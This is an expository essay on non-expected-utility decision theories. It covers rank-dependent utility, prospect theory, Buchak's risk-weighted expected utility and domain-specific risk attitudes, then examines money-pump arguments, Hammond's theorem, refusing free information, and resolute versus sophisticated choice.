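The simplest way to weight probabilities, replacing each probability p in the expected-utility sum with a weight w(p), doesn't work, as Diecidue and Wakker (2001) show in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*. If the weights always add up to one, w(p) must equal p, and the result is expected utility again. If they don't, the agent can prefer a lottery that is worse in every case. For example, suppose utility equals money and w(p) = p². A coin toss between $100 and $110 then scores ¼·100 + ¼·110 = 52.5, so the agent would rather have $60 for sure, although both sides of the coin pay more.

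John Quiggin avoided this in 1982 with anticipated utility, now better known as rank-dependent utility. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) later made a small repair to his axioms. In this theory, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker describe a pessimist with equal chances of 30, 20 and 10, who might give half of their attention to the 10, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 becomes a 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome and gets less attention, though it is as likely as before.

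The formula applies w to the chance of doing at least so well:

weight of xᵢ = w(P(at least xᵢ)) − w(P(better than xᵢ))

and the score is the sum of each outcome's weight times its utility. With w(p) = p², three equally likely outcomes get weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 from best to worst. The weights always add up to one, and the agent respects stochastic dominance as long as w is increasing. A convex w, such as p², describes a pessimist and a concave one an optimist. Experimenters often find a w that is concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones. People with such a w give extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes, which may be why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance.

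The matching axiom restricts the sure-thing principle to acts that rank the states in the same order, called comonotonic acts. In the Allais table, the 1% ticket pays less than the 89% tickets in B but more than them in C. The restricted principle therefore does not link the two choices, and the agent may choose A and D. Suppose instead that the 89% tickets pay $6M in both gambles of one pair and $10M in both gambles of the other. Those tickets are then the best in all four gambles, and the 1% ticket never pays more than the 10% tickets, so the restricted principle applies and forbids switching between the pairs.

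Rank-dependent utility does not allow the parent's preference either, since a toss between two equally good outcomes has the same utility as each outcome. But it does allow an agent to rank a mixture of two equally good gambles below both of them, which betweenness rules out. If utility equals money and w(p) = p², the agent is indifferent between $25 for sure and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. An even mixture of these gives $100 a quarter of the time, $25 half of the time and nothing otherwise. It scores 25·w(0.75) + 75·w(0.25) = 18.75, less than the 25 that each part scores.

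### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted rank-dependent weights to repair prospect theory, their model of how people choose. The original 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it could violate dominance. They had dealt with this by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest, an assumption some critics disliked.

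In the new version, cumulative prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth, and evaluate the two sides separately. Suppose someone rolls a die, wins the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. The gains contribute

v(6)·w⁺(1/6) + v(4)·[w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6)] + v(2)·[w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3)]

where v is the value of a gain or loss and w⁺ is the weighting function for gains. The losses have their own function, w⁻, which counts upward from the worst loss, and the total is the sum of the two parts. The function v flattens out with distance from zero in both directions and is steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting functions are steep near 0 and near 1, so a rise in the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% matters more than a rise from 30% to 40%.

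Together these curves produce a fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Wakker and Tversky, 1993) provides axioms for the model, in which an outcome's rank and sign both matter.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested independence without stating any probabilities. They offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 after a large rise, nothing after a slightly smaller one and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid in the "otherwise" case, and 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. The 53% who made both choices violated independence.

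Tversky and Kahneman offer this as a description of behaviour. It would be odd as advice, because the reference point depends on how someone frames the decision, so the same final outcomes can lead to different choices depending on whether they are described as gains or losses.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) has the same mathematical form as Quiggin's theory, except that the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. Buchak, however, proposes it as a standard of rationality. With the outcomes in order from worst to best,

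REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ))·(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i = 2 to n

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds each further gain in utility, weighted by r(p), where r is her risk function and p is the probability of getting at least that much. The risk function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

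Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M be 0, 1 and 2. The Allais gambles then have the following values.

| Gamble | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | r(0.99)·1 + r(0.10)·1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | r(0.11)·1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | r(0.10)·1 + r(0.10)·1 = 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The REU maximizer chooses A and D, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities chooses B and D. In each pair, the riskier gamble adds a 10% chance of the second unit of utility, which raises REU by 0.01, and lowers the chance of the first by one percentage point. That reduction lowers REU by 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. A convex r can never produce the reverse pattern, B and C, because the drop from 100% always lowers REU by at least as much as the drop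 from 11%.

Buchak's main argument is that attitude to risk is a third ingredient of preference, alongside belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but prefers one cup for sure to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory can represent this caution only through the utility function, so it must treat the second cup as adding less utility than the first, even though the drinker considers them equally good.

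REU lets us take the report at face value, and it also handles Rabin's problem about small bets. With utility linear in money and r(p) = p², an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 has a value of −100 + ¼·210 = −47.5 relative to present wealth, so the agent refuses it at every level of wealth. The same agent accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount over $3,000.

Allais instead added to expected utility a term for the spread and lopsidedness of a gamble, so that riskiness is itself something the agent likes or dislikes. For Buchak, the agent cares only about the outcomes but must decide how much the worse possibilities should count against the better ones. The Encyclopedia compares this to distributing goods fairly among one's possible future selves. A rational agent must give every possible improvement some weight, but in Buchak's view, taking the means to one's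 ends does not require that weight to be exactly proportional to the improvement's probability.

Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the axioms separate an agent's probabilities, utilities and risk function. We can infer the probabilities from which events the agent would rather bet on, the utilities from which trade-offs they find equal when the acts rank the events in the same order, and the risk function from how much compensation they need elsewhere for a worse result in the best event. This is a reason to prefer REU to a looser rule that only fits the Allais choices, although it doesn't by itself show that a rational agent may choose any risk function r.

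### Can the utilities absorb the attitude to risk?

Richard Pettigrew accepts that people who maximize risk-weighted expected utility (REU) can be rational but denies that they depart from expected utility. According to Buchak, he redescribes each outcome as a pair of the outcome and the act that led to it, and gives the pair a new utility, u*. To find u*, he takes the total contribution that outcomes of a given utility make to the act's REU and divides it by their total probability. Multiplying each u* by that probability and adding the results gives an expected utility equal to the act's REU.

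If an act has a 0.3 chance of utility 3, a 0.3 chance of 5 and a 0.4 chance of 6, and r(p) = p², its REU is 3 + 0.49·2 + 0.16·1 = 4.14. The values of u* are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted average is also 0.3·5.1 + 0.3·5.5 + 0.4·2.4 = 4.14.

Buchak had argued earlier that no such scheme could be consistent. Two events that lead to equally good outcomes can be listed in either order, and the order changed the values in the scheme Buchak considered. Pettigrew avoids this by lumping equal outcomes together, and Buchak concedes the point. Buchak now objects that u* doesn't measure anything. The best of the three outcomes gets the lowest value, although the agent would rather have it for sure than either of the others. Worse, subtracting a constant from the original utilities changes no preference but does change the order of the u* values.

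| Original utilities | u* of worst | u* of middle | u* of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 (subtract 3) | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 (subtract 5) | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences, but each puts the redescribed outcomes in a different order. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks these outcomes, u* cannot track it. Someone who treats utility only as a way to represent choices may not mind, since the averages still give the right choices. But then the redescription shows only that one can write REU as an average. It does not identify a desire that explains the choices, and Buchak's three ingredients explain them better.

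Pettigrew's second argument treats the value of an act as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, another pays 100 if the same coin lands tails and 0 otherwise, and a third option pays a sure 50. Expected utility values all three at 50. With r(p) = p², REU values each bet at 25 and the sure option at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for REU, which makes the REU estimates less accurate.

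Buchak replies that this makes the set of estimates inferior, not the agent's choices. The agent never picks an act that another act beats in every state. The argument therefore works only if a rational agent's evaluations must be estimates. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) holds that interpreting even expected utility as an estimate is useful for some purposes but inessential for comparing gambles. Without some further reason to treat evaluations as estimates, Pettigrew's second argument assumes much of what is in dispute.

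### Infinite caution

REU is poorly suited to agents who care above all about the worst case. The maximin rule, which ranks gambles by their worst outcome alone, is REU with r(p) = 0 for every p below 1. Because r is flat below 1, improvements to the other outcomes don't affect the ranking. A maximin agent is therefore indifferent between a 99% and a 1% chance of a million, with nothing otherwise, which violates stochastic dominance.

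Easwaran instead keeps r strictly increasing and lets it go to infinity as p approaches 1, as in his example r(p) = −log(1 − p). The worst outcome then gets infinite weight, so the agent always prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome. When two gambles have the same worst outcome, the infinite parts cancel and the agent compares the rest in the usual way, which preserves dominance. If r goes to minus infinity at p = 0, the result is the opposite rule, maximax, which compares best outcomes first.

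In the Allais gambles, A beats B because A's worst outcome is a million. C and D can both pay nothing, so classic maximin treats them as equal. But Easwaran's function, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, gives C a score of −log(0.89) = 0.117 and D a score of −2·log(0.90) = 0.211. The agent therefore chooses A and D, as Buchak's agent does.

This extension gives up two of Buchak's axioms, both of which prevent any outcome from having infinite weight. If the worst outcome has infinite weight, then in principle no prize can compensate for even the slightest worsening of it. However, most real options carry some small risk of death, so they will often tie on the worst outcome, and the agent then decides using the finite weights. Giving infinite weight to both the best and worst outcomes also violates completeness, because the agent cannot compare a gamble that has the better maximum with one that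 has the better minimum.

### Different attitudes to different kinds of prize

Under all the rank-dependent rules, replacing one sure outcome in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's score. In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) describe a traveller whose preferences violate this. The traveller values a holiday in Rome at $3,000, one in New York at $2,950 and one in Barcelona at $2,800. The traveller is risk neutral about money, so a coin toss between $3,000 and $2,800 is worth $2,900, less than the value of the New York holiday. Yet the traveller prefers a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona to a certain trip to New York, because uncertainty about which city to visit is less unpleasant than uncertainty about money, or even enjoyable.

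In Dillenberger and Lu's model, the agent sorts prizes into domains and has a separate attitude to risk in each. The score of a lottery is

V = Σ P(Dᵢ)·φᵢ⁻¹(Σ qᵢ(x)·φᵢ(u(x)))

where P(Dᵢ) is the chance that the prize comes from domain Dᵢ, and qᵢ(x) is the chance of prize x given that it does. The inner sum is an expected utility, after the function φᵢ has bent the utilities to reflect the attitude to risk in that domain. The inverse function turns the result back into a value on the common scale, and the outer sum averages across domains.

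Suppose the traveller's utilities for Barcelona, New York and Rome are 0, 3/4 and 1, the same as those of their cash equivalents. For money, φ(t) = t, so a coin toss between $2,800 and $3,000 has a value of 1/2. For cities, φ(t) = t⁴, so a toss between Barcelona and Rome has a value of (1/2)^¼, or about 0.84, and the traveller prefers it to New York. Replacing Rome with $3,000 would reduce the toss's value to 1/2, because the two prizes would come from different domains.

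Independence still holds for lotteries within a single domain and for mixtures that change only the probability of each domain. It can fail when a mixture changes the odds within a domain while other domains are also possible. Under a further axiom, symmetry, the agent does not care which domain supplies the better prize.

The domains need not match obvious categories. The same traveller might treat risky mountain holidays like money. An observer can work out the grouping, except in some borderline cases, from choices among lotteries with at most three prizes. Knowing the grouping could help an economist decide whether someone's caution about health insurance predicts their caution about investments. Dillenberger and Lu cite evidence that such attitudes often don't carry over, including a 2011 finding that households are more risk averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their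 cars.

The theory cannot account for the Allais choices if all sums of money belong to one domain, because the agent then maximizes expected utility over them. Dillenberger and Lu suggest an extension that would also relax independence within domains, but the model would be less simple.

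## Can an agent that breaks independence be led into a sure loss?

An agent can follow one of these rules without contradicting itself in any single choice and still do badly over a series. When independence fails, the agent may rank two gambles one way while they are parts of a larger gamble, and the opposite way once the other parts have been ruled out. Someone who knows this can offer the agent one trade before its ranking reverses and another after.

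The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) maximizer from the Allais example has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M. Suppose that 89 of Allais's hundred tickets are white and eleven are red, and that a "big bet" pays $5M with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. On its own, the big bet has an REU of r(10/11)·2 = 1.65, so the agent prefers it to a sure million, which has an REU of 1. But if the agent gets the big bet on a red ticket and $1M on a white one, the result is Allais's gamble B, which has an REU of only 0.9901, so the agent prefers gamble A, the sure million.

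A trader can exploit a naive agent that owns gamble B. The trader first offers gamble A in exchange, for a fee of $5,000. If utility rises steadily up to the first million, paying the fee leaves an REU of 0.995, so the agent accepts. The trader then reveals the colour of the winning ticket. If it is red, the trader offers the big bet in exchange for the million, and the agent accepts again. Whichever ticket wins, the agent ends up with what gamble B would have paid, less $5,000. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap the million back, so it avoids the loss by refusing the first trade and keeping gamble B.

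### A pump for agents with foresight

Gustafsson has a money pump that also works on sophisticated agents. He assumes the agent knows all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. This time the agent starts with the sure million.

1. Before revealing the colour of the winning ticket, the trader offers to make no further offers in return for $5,000. If the agent pays, it gets $995,000 on any ticket.
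2. If the agent refuses, the trader reveals the colour. On a white ticket the agent gets $1M.
3. On a red ticket, the trader offers to exchange the million for the big bet, free of charge. The agent can accept or keep the million.

A sophisticated agent works backward from the last choice.

| Point of choice | Option | REU |
|---|---|---|
| After a red ticket | Keep the million | 1 |
| After a red ticket | Take the big bet | 1.65 |
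| At the start | Pay $5,000 | 0.995 |
| At the start | Refuse, then take the big bet on red | 0.9901 |
| At the start | Refuse, then keep the million on red | 1 |

At the start, the agent ranks the last plan highest but knows it would not follow that plan. If it refused to pay, it would later swap and end up with gamble B, so it pays $5,000 to block the swap, and would pay up to $9,900. If it had turned down both offers, it would have been $5,000 richer on every ticket.

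The same tree can be used to exploit anyone who prefers X to Y but prefers the Y-mixture to the X-mixture. The agent starts with the Y-mixture, foresees swapping Y for X, and pays to prevent the swap. Gustafsson's argument that such preferences are irrational has six premises.

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account now, at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally. |
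| Separability | Whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. |
| Unexploitability | The agent does not knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free by following an available plan. |
| Continuity of preference | If the agent prefers one prospect to another, it would still prefer it after some small loss. |
| Possibility | The series of offers could occur. |
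| Invulnerability | If preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. |

This continuity premise is weaker than the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. It only guarantees that some fee is small enough for the agent to pay.

Backward induction is often controversial because it can require an agent to trust its own future rationality even after it has made a mistake. Gustafsson's pump works without this assumption. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent could then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so it would still choose rationally there and take the big bet. But then refusing the first offer would lead to gamble B, which the agent likes less than paying, so refusing would be irrational.

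Under the invulnerability premise, it doesn't matter whether such traders exist. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. The conclusion is therefore about the structure of the preferences, and a person who breaks independence may never lose money because of it. A critic who cares only about how well a rule performs in practice can accept every earlier step without accepting this premise.

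The argument depends most on separability. Without that assumption, an agent who sees a red ticket could keep the million because it had planned to, even though it would take the big bet if offered the same choice with no earlier plan.

### Why the stronger axioms need more premises

The money pump supports only the weak version of independence, which is not enough to prove the expected-utility theorem. An agent who prefers X to Y but is indifferent between their mixtures with Z violates the strong version, yet has no reason to pay to swap one mixture for the other.

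Gustafsson turns the indifference into a reversal by making X slightly worse. Let X⁻ be X with a loss small enough that the agent still prefers X⁻ to Y. Mixing X⁻ with Z gives a worse lottery than mixing X with Z, which the agent found as good as mixing Y with Z. The agent must therefore prefer the Y-mixture to the X⁻-mixture. Since it also prefers X⁻ to Y, the original pump applies.

This argument assumes transitivity, completeness, and a dominance principle that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. Without completeness, an agent who cannot compare the mixtures would escape the argument. The dominance principle is hard to reject, and someone who dislikes risk has no special reason to reject it. The principle also rules out Gustafsson's counterexample with "cancelling" outcomes.

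The biconditional version also forbids being indifferent between X and Y while preferring one mixture to the other, as the parent who would rather toss a coin for the gift does. Gustafsson again adds a small loss, and also assumes that one prospect is worse than another if it is worse in one respect the agent cares about and the same in all others.

Suppose that giving the gift to the older child costs a dollar in postage. The parent would now rather give it to the younger child, but still prefers the toss to giving it to the younger child outright. If the older child wins the toss, a trader will offer to redirect the gift to the younger child, which would save the parent the dollar. A parent who would accept this offer knows that the younger child will get the gift either way, so the toss gives the older child no real chance. The parent therefore pays the trader in advance not to make the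 offer.

The story is less convincing than the one about the million. Most parents would refuse to redirect the gift, because the older child has won it fairly. Either they count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, in which case their preferences don't break independence, or they let a past event affect the choice and so reject separability.

### A pump aimed at the Allais choices

Choosing A over B and D over C doesn't settle whether someone prefers a sure million to the big bet on its own. If they prefer the big bet, as the REU agent does, the trader can use the first pair of gambles. If they prefer the million, the trader can use the second pair, starting from D and offering to swap the big bet for the million after a red ticket. If they are indifferent, the basic pump doesn't work.

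Gustafsson's second pump covers all three cases. The agent starts with a ticket for a fair coin toss that yields gamble C on heads and gamble B on tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange C for D, or B for A, for a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.005. The REU agent will accept either way:

D less the fee: 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, against 0.0121 for C

A less the fee: 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, against 0.9901 for B

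Before the toss, the trader offers to cancel these exchanges for half the fee. The agent must now consider the coin and the tickets together. An even chance of C or B gives a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1M and a 5% chance of $5M. An even chance of D or A gives the same probabilities, so the exchanges don't change the agent's overall chances.

| Plan before the toss | REU |
|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 0.305 |
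| Pay half the fee now | 0.3025 |
| Refuse now, pay the full fee after the toss | 0.300 |

The agent expects to pay the full fee after the toss, so it pays half the fee now to avoid that. Again, it could have kept what it had without paying anything.

This pump assumes another dominance principle instead of a preference between the million and the big bet. Under this principle, the agent must prefer one lottery to another if we can pair their outcomes so that each pair is equally likely and the first lottery always has the better outcome. As Gustafsson pointed out in the 2020 article, Buchak accepts an even stronger principle, so a defender of REU can't object to this step. Gustafsson also gave an earlier form of the argument there, without the offer before the toss, and traced it to a 1968 book by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In that form, the agent follows its preference after heads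 and after tails and so carries out a plan that another plan dominates. Adding the offer before the toss turns the argument into a money pump.

### Hammond's theorem

A money pump needs a trader, but the economist Peter Hammond derived independence without one. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he considered rules for choosing in decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram that shows, in order, an agent's choices and the chance events between them, with a consequence at the end of each path. A rule marks one or more options as acceptable at every point of choice.

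*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) sets out the three conditions behind the theorem. The rule must cover every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences. It must be consistent in subtrees, meaning that the same options are acceptable at a point whether the agent treats what remains as a complete problem or as the end of a longer one. It must also be consequentialist in the special sense that, if two trees make the same lotteries achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever their shapes.

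Independence follows from comparing two trees. In one, the agent chooses at the start between the X-mixture and the Y-mixture. In the other, a chance event comes first. With probability p the agent then chooses between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z. The same two mixtures are achievable in both trees, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same one in each. By consistency, its choice after the chance event must match the choice it would make if it had been offered only X and Y from the start. It therefore chooses the X-mixture over the Y-mixture exactly when it chooses X over Y.

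Hammond's consistency condition is separability. His consequentialism condition adds something close to dynamic consistency, although the word "consequentialism" is often used to mean separability. An agent who chooses a mixture at the start in effect adopts a plan for what to do if the choice between X and Y comes up, and the agent's later choice has to agree with that plan.

The argument uses other decision trees to derive a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. It also requires every chance event to have positive probability. If p could be zero, both mixtures would be Z, and the argument would force the agent to be indifferent between any X and Y.

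The three conditions alone do not imply expected utility. Hammond's counterexample involves three consequences, which we can call good, fair and terrible. The agent always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of "terrible" and considers the chance of "good" only to break ties. These preferences satisfy independence, but no set of utilities represents them, because no gain in the chance of a good consequence makes up for any added chance of a terrible one. Requiring acceptable behaviour to vary continuously with the probabilities excludes such cases, and the agent must then maximize expected utility.

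The theorem also doesn't show that someone who breaks independence loses anything, or which condition such a person should give up. A sophisticated REU agent satisfies consistency, because after a red ticket it takes the big bet, just as it would if the bet came up on its own. But if it can commit itself before the draw, it chooses the sure million. What it ends up with therefore depends on the shape of the tree, which violates consequentialism. A resolute agent carries out its plan to keep the million, so it ends up with the same lottery in both trees. It violates consistency instead, because it would take the big bet in a fresh choice.

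Hammond regards consistency as "almost tautological", since an agent who has reached a point in a tree can only decide about the rest of the tree. If a past resolution matters, Hammond would include it in the consequences. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if everything that could matter counts as a consequence, and the conditions have content only once we fix a list of consequences. An Allais chooser could ask to add "nothing, after giving up a sure million" to the list. The theorem doesn't determine whether to allow this, for the same reason that independence alone doesn't determine how to describe outcomes. A longer list also makes it harder to accept that a rule must cover every tree, because some trees will be impossible, such as one in which a child is certain to win a fair toss.

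Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of mistakes an agent could have foreseen. In Savage's example, a man buying a new car is tempted to order a radio with it because the extra $93.85 seems trifling next to the car's price. He then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences can guide behaviour in every finite decision tree without leading to predictably regrettable consequences if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict version of the sure-thing principle.

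The difficulty is that the REU agent in the pump changes its judgment of the swap. Giving up the million on a red ticket looks like the mistake before the agent knows the colour, but keeping the million looks like the mistake once it knows the ticket is red. Hammond's definition requires the same standard of regret to fit both the whole tree and the part that remains, so a critic who thinks an agent may keep judging from its original standpoint will reject the definition along with the original conditions.

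### Refusing free information

The agent in the pump pays to avoid an offer, but it could get the same protection by not learning the colour of the ticket. This is surprising because information seems harmless if one is free to ignore it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it can't hurt an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose the agent can either choose an act a now or first learn which of several findings e is true. Choosing now means picking one act for all findings, while learning first allows a different act for each. Hence

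max over a of Σ P(e)·EU(a given e) ≤ Σ P(e)·(max over a of EU(a given e))

The left side is the expected utility of the best choice now, and the right side is the expected utility of looking first. Looking is strictly better if some finding with positive probability would make the agent's present choice worse than another.

The theorem requires that the information be free and that the possible findings be mutually exclusive, with the agent certain to learn the true one. The agent must expect to update its probabilities by conditioning on the finding and then to maximize expected utility. Looking must not remove options or change what the outcomes are worth, so the theorem doesn't cover a patient who would be miserable to learn about an incurable disease. The state of the world must also not depend on the agent's choice, a condition that the philosopher Michael Nielsen has connected to the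 case for causal decision theory.

The proof also uses the fact that an act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities under the different findings. REU lacks this property. Gamble B has an REU of 1.65 given a red ticket and 1 given a white one, which average to 0.11·1.65 + 0.89·1 = 1.07, but the REU of the whole gamble is 0.9901. An agent who must choose between A and B without knowing the colour picks A, which is worth 1. If it learns the colour first, it will pick B on red, and the two gambles pay the same on white, so its choices amount to taking gamble B. Judged before the colour is known, this plan is worth 0.9901, so the sophisticated agent turns down the free information.

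Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this is a general hazard of breaking independence. An agent that breaks it, foresees its later choices and will make them by the same preferences can prefer not to receive information. Such cases arise in the decision trees of Gustafsson's basic pump without the fee, where the agent would rather commit itself before learning the result of the chance event.

Whether this counts against the violator depends on why information is valuable. In *Don't Look Now*, Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow argue that Good's advice to look before choosing is not a platitude and may be false. They think the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way of doing this.

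We can see the difference by giving the REU agent a machine that reads the ticket and follows the agent's instructions. The agent can tell it to choose A on every ticket, or to choose B on red and A on white. The machine can never make the agent's prospects worse by the agent's own ranking, because the agent can tell it to ignore the colour. The REU agent therefore has no objection to letting its act depend on the facts, but it objects to learning them because it will then choose in a way that it now disapproves of. An expected-utility maximizer who expected to misread the evidence might avoid it for a similar reason, but the REU agent expects to apply its own rule perfectly. Ahmed and Salow's principle therefore makes the refusal to learn less strange, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the earlier and later choices.

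### Does the agent choose a dominated strategy?

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, strengthens the case against this refusal by adding a bonus. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent the ticket's colour and to raise the utility of every outcome by 0.005. The agent knows that it would then choose gamble B on red, so it values accepting the offer at 0.9951. It refuses because it values gamble A without the bonus at 1. But accepting and then choosing A would be worth 1.005, and would give more utility on every ticket than A without the bonus. Briggs concludes that REU theory permits dominated strategies, meaning series of choices that are worse than some available alternative in every state.

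Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a better one is available, but denies that the better one is available to a sophisticated agent. Someone without a coupon makes no mistake by paying full price for a baseball ticket. Similarly, the agent can accept the bonus now and will be able to choose A later, but it can never choose both at once. Briggs replies that a strategy can be available even if the agent can't choose all of it at once, because the agent only has to take each step when it comes.

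Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves at different times, each of which makes its own decisions and must treat the others' choices as facts. This view supports sophisticated choice and turns Briggs's problem into a game between two players. The first decides whether to accept the information and the bonus, and the second, who knows the colour, chooses between the gambles. Given what the second player will do, the first does best to refuse. Both would have been better off if the first had accepted and the second had chosen A, but most game theorists don't call players irrational when each does the best they can and the joint result is poor. On the other view, the agent is the whole person over time, who can choose an entire strategy. Such an agent has no reason to treat its later choices as fixed, so it can adopt the better strategy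 and should choose A as planned.

A critic who assumes both sophisticated choice and the availability of the whole strategy therefore needs an account of agency that supports assuming them together. Buchak accepts that anyone who has such an account, and who thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy, must reject REU.

Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at the agent's preferences, not at the first choice. Paying the trader may be the best thing to do for someone with these preferences, but the preferences put the better plan out of reach. The comparison with two players also helps the defence less than it seems to, because two people can conflict by wanting different things, and neither has to answer for the other's desires. Here both selves have the same utilities and the same attitude to risk, and the later one just knows more. An expected-utility maximizer in the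 same position would have no conflict, so the loss does come from violating independence. Buchak can still deny that incurring such a loss is irrational, since no single choice goes against the preferences the agent has when making it.

Briggs also raises a practical problem. An expected-utility maximizer can work out the value of part of a gamble once and use the result wherever that part appears. The REU agent can't do this with the big bet. The agent prefers the bet to a sure million when it stands alone or when the white tickets pay nothing, but prefers the sure million when the white tickets pay a million. The agent may therefore have to consider a whole decision at once where others can divide it up. Buchak accepts that this is a disadvantage but maintains that REU agents can still simplify their problems in natural ways.

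If the agent is the whole person over time, the money pump fails at the second offer because the agent sticks to the plan and keeps the million on a red ticket. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) proposes ways to compute such plans through cooperation between a person's successive selves, so that the person avoids money pumps and never pays to avoid information.

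## Can keeping to a plan protect such an agent?

The money pumps and Hammond's theorem both assume separability, meaning that the agent decides afresh at each point. The 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* centers its case against expected utility on this assumption. An agent that does not decide this way can violate independence and still follow its earlier plan. Whether this makes the agent safe is a separate question from whether it makes the agent rational.

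### One tree, three agents

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito works through a decision tree from Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A player who enters a game has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. The player can instead take an exit prize, which pays $2,401 if they would have reached the choice and $1 if they would not.

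Suppose the player has common-ratio preferences. They prefer $2,400 for sure to the gamble, but before the draw they prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The exit prize pays $1 more than entering and taking the $2,400, whatever the draw, but the player would rather enter and take the gamble than take the exit prize.

| Agent | First choice | Choice after a lucky draw | Prospect at the start |
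|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enter | $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Exit | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Enter | Gamble | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The naive agent enters because it wants the gamble, then changes its mind and ends up a dollar poorer than if it had taken the exit prize. The sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind and leaves. Only the resolute agent gets the prospect that all three ranked highest at the start.

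The distinction between naive and sophisticated choice comes from work on changing tastes, which the economist Robert Strotz began in 1956. Hammond's example was a person who would like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but would want to continue once addicted. A naive person becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one tries the drug and stops. In McClennen's tree, however, the player's tastes don't change, and the ranking reverses only because the 66% chance of winning nothing is gone.

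### When foresight costs money

*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps, because they never form a plan they will later abandon. In a comment, Elliott Thornley objected that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson's pump exploits sophisticated agents in this way. McClennen's tree does too if the exit prize is replaced with an offer to commit the player to the gamble in advance for $1. The sophisticated agent could have the gamble for free, but it pays the $1 because it would otherwise take the $2,400.

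The naive agent does not pay in this version, because it expects to choose the gamble. It then takes the $2,400 instead. That isn't what it wanted at the start, but no other plan would have left it richer on every draw. Foresight therefore prevents a sure loss in the original tree but causes one in the altered tree. The resolute agent avoids a sure loss in both. The post was later corrected with a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

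### McClennen's plans and Machina's past risks

McClennen broke the case for independence into several conditions on choice over time, including dynamic consistency, separability, and two conditions about plans. The first, simple reduction, requires an agent that makes only one choice, at the start, to rank its options by the lotteries they produce. The second, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires the agent to judge a plan the same way whether it must carry out the steps itself or can hand the whole plan to a machine at the start.

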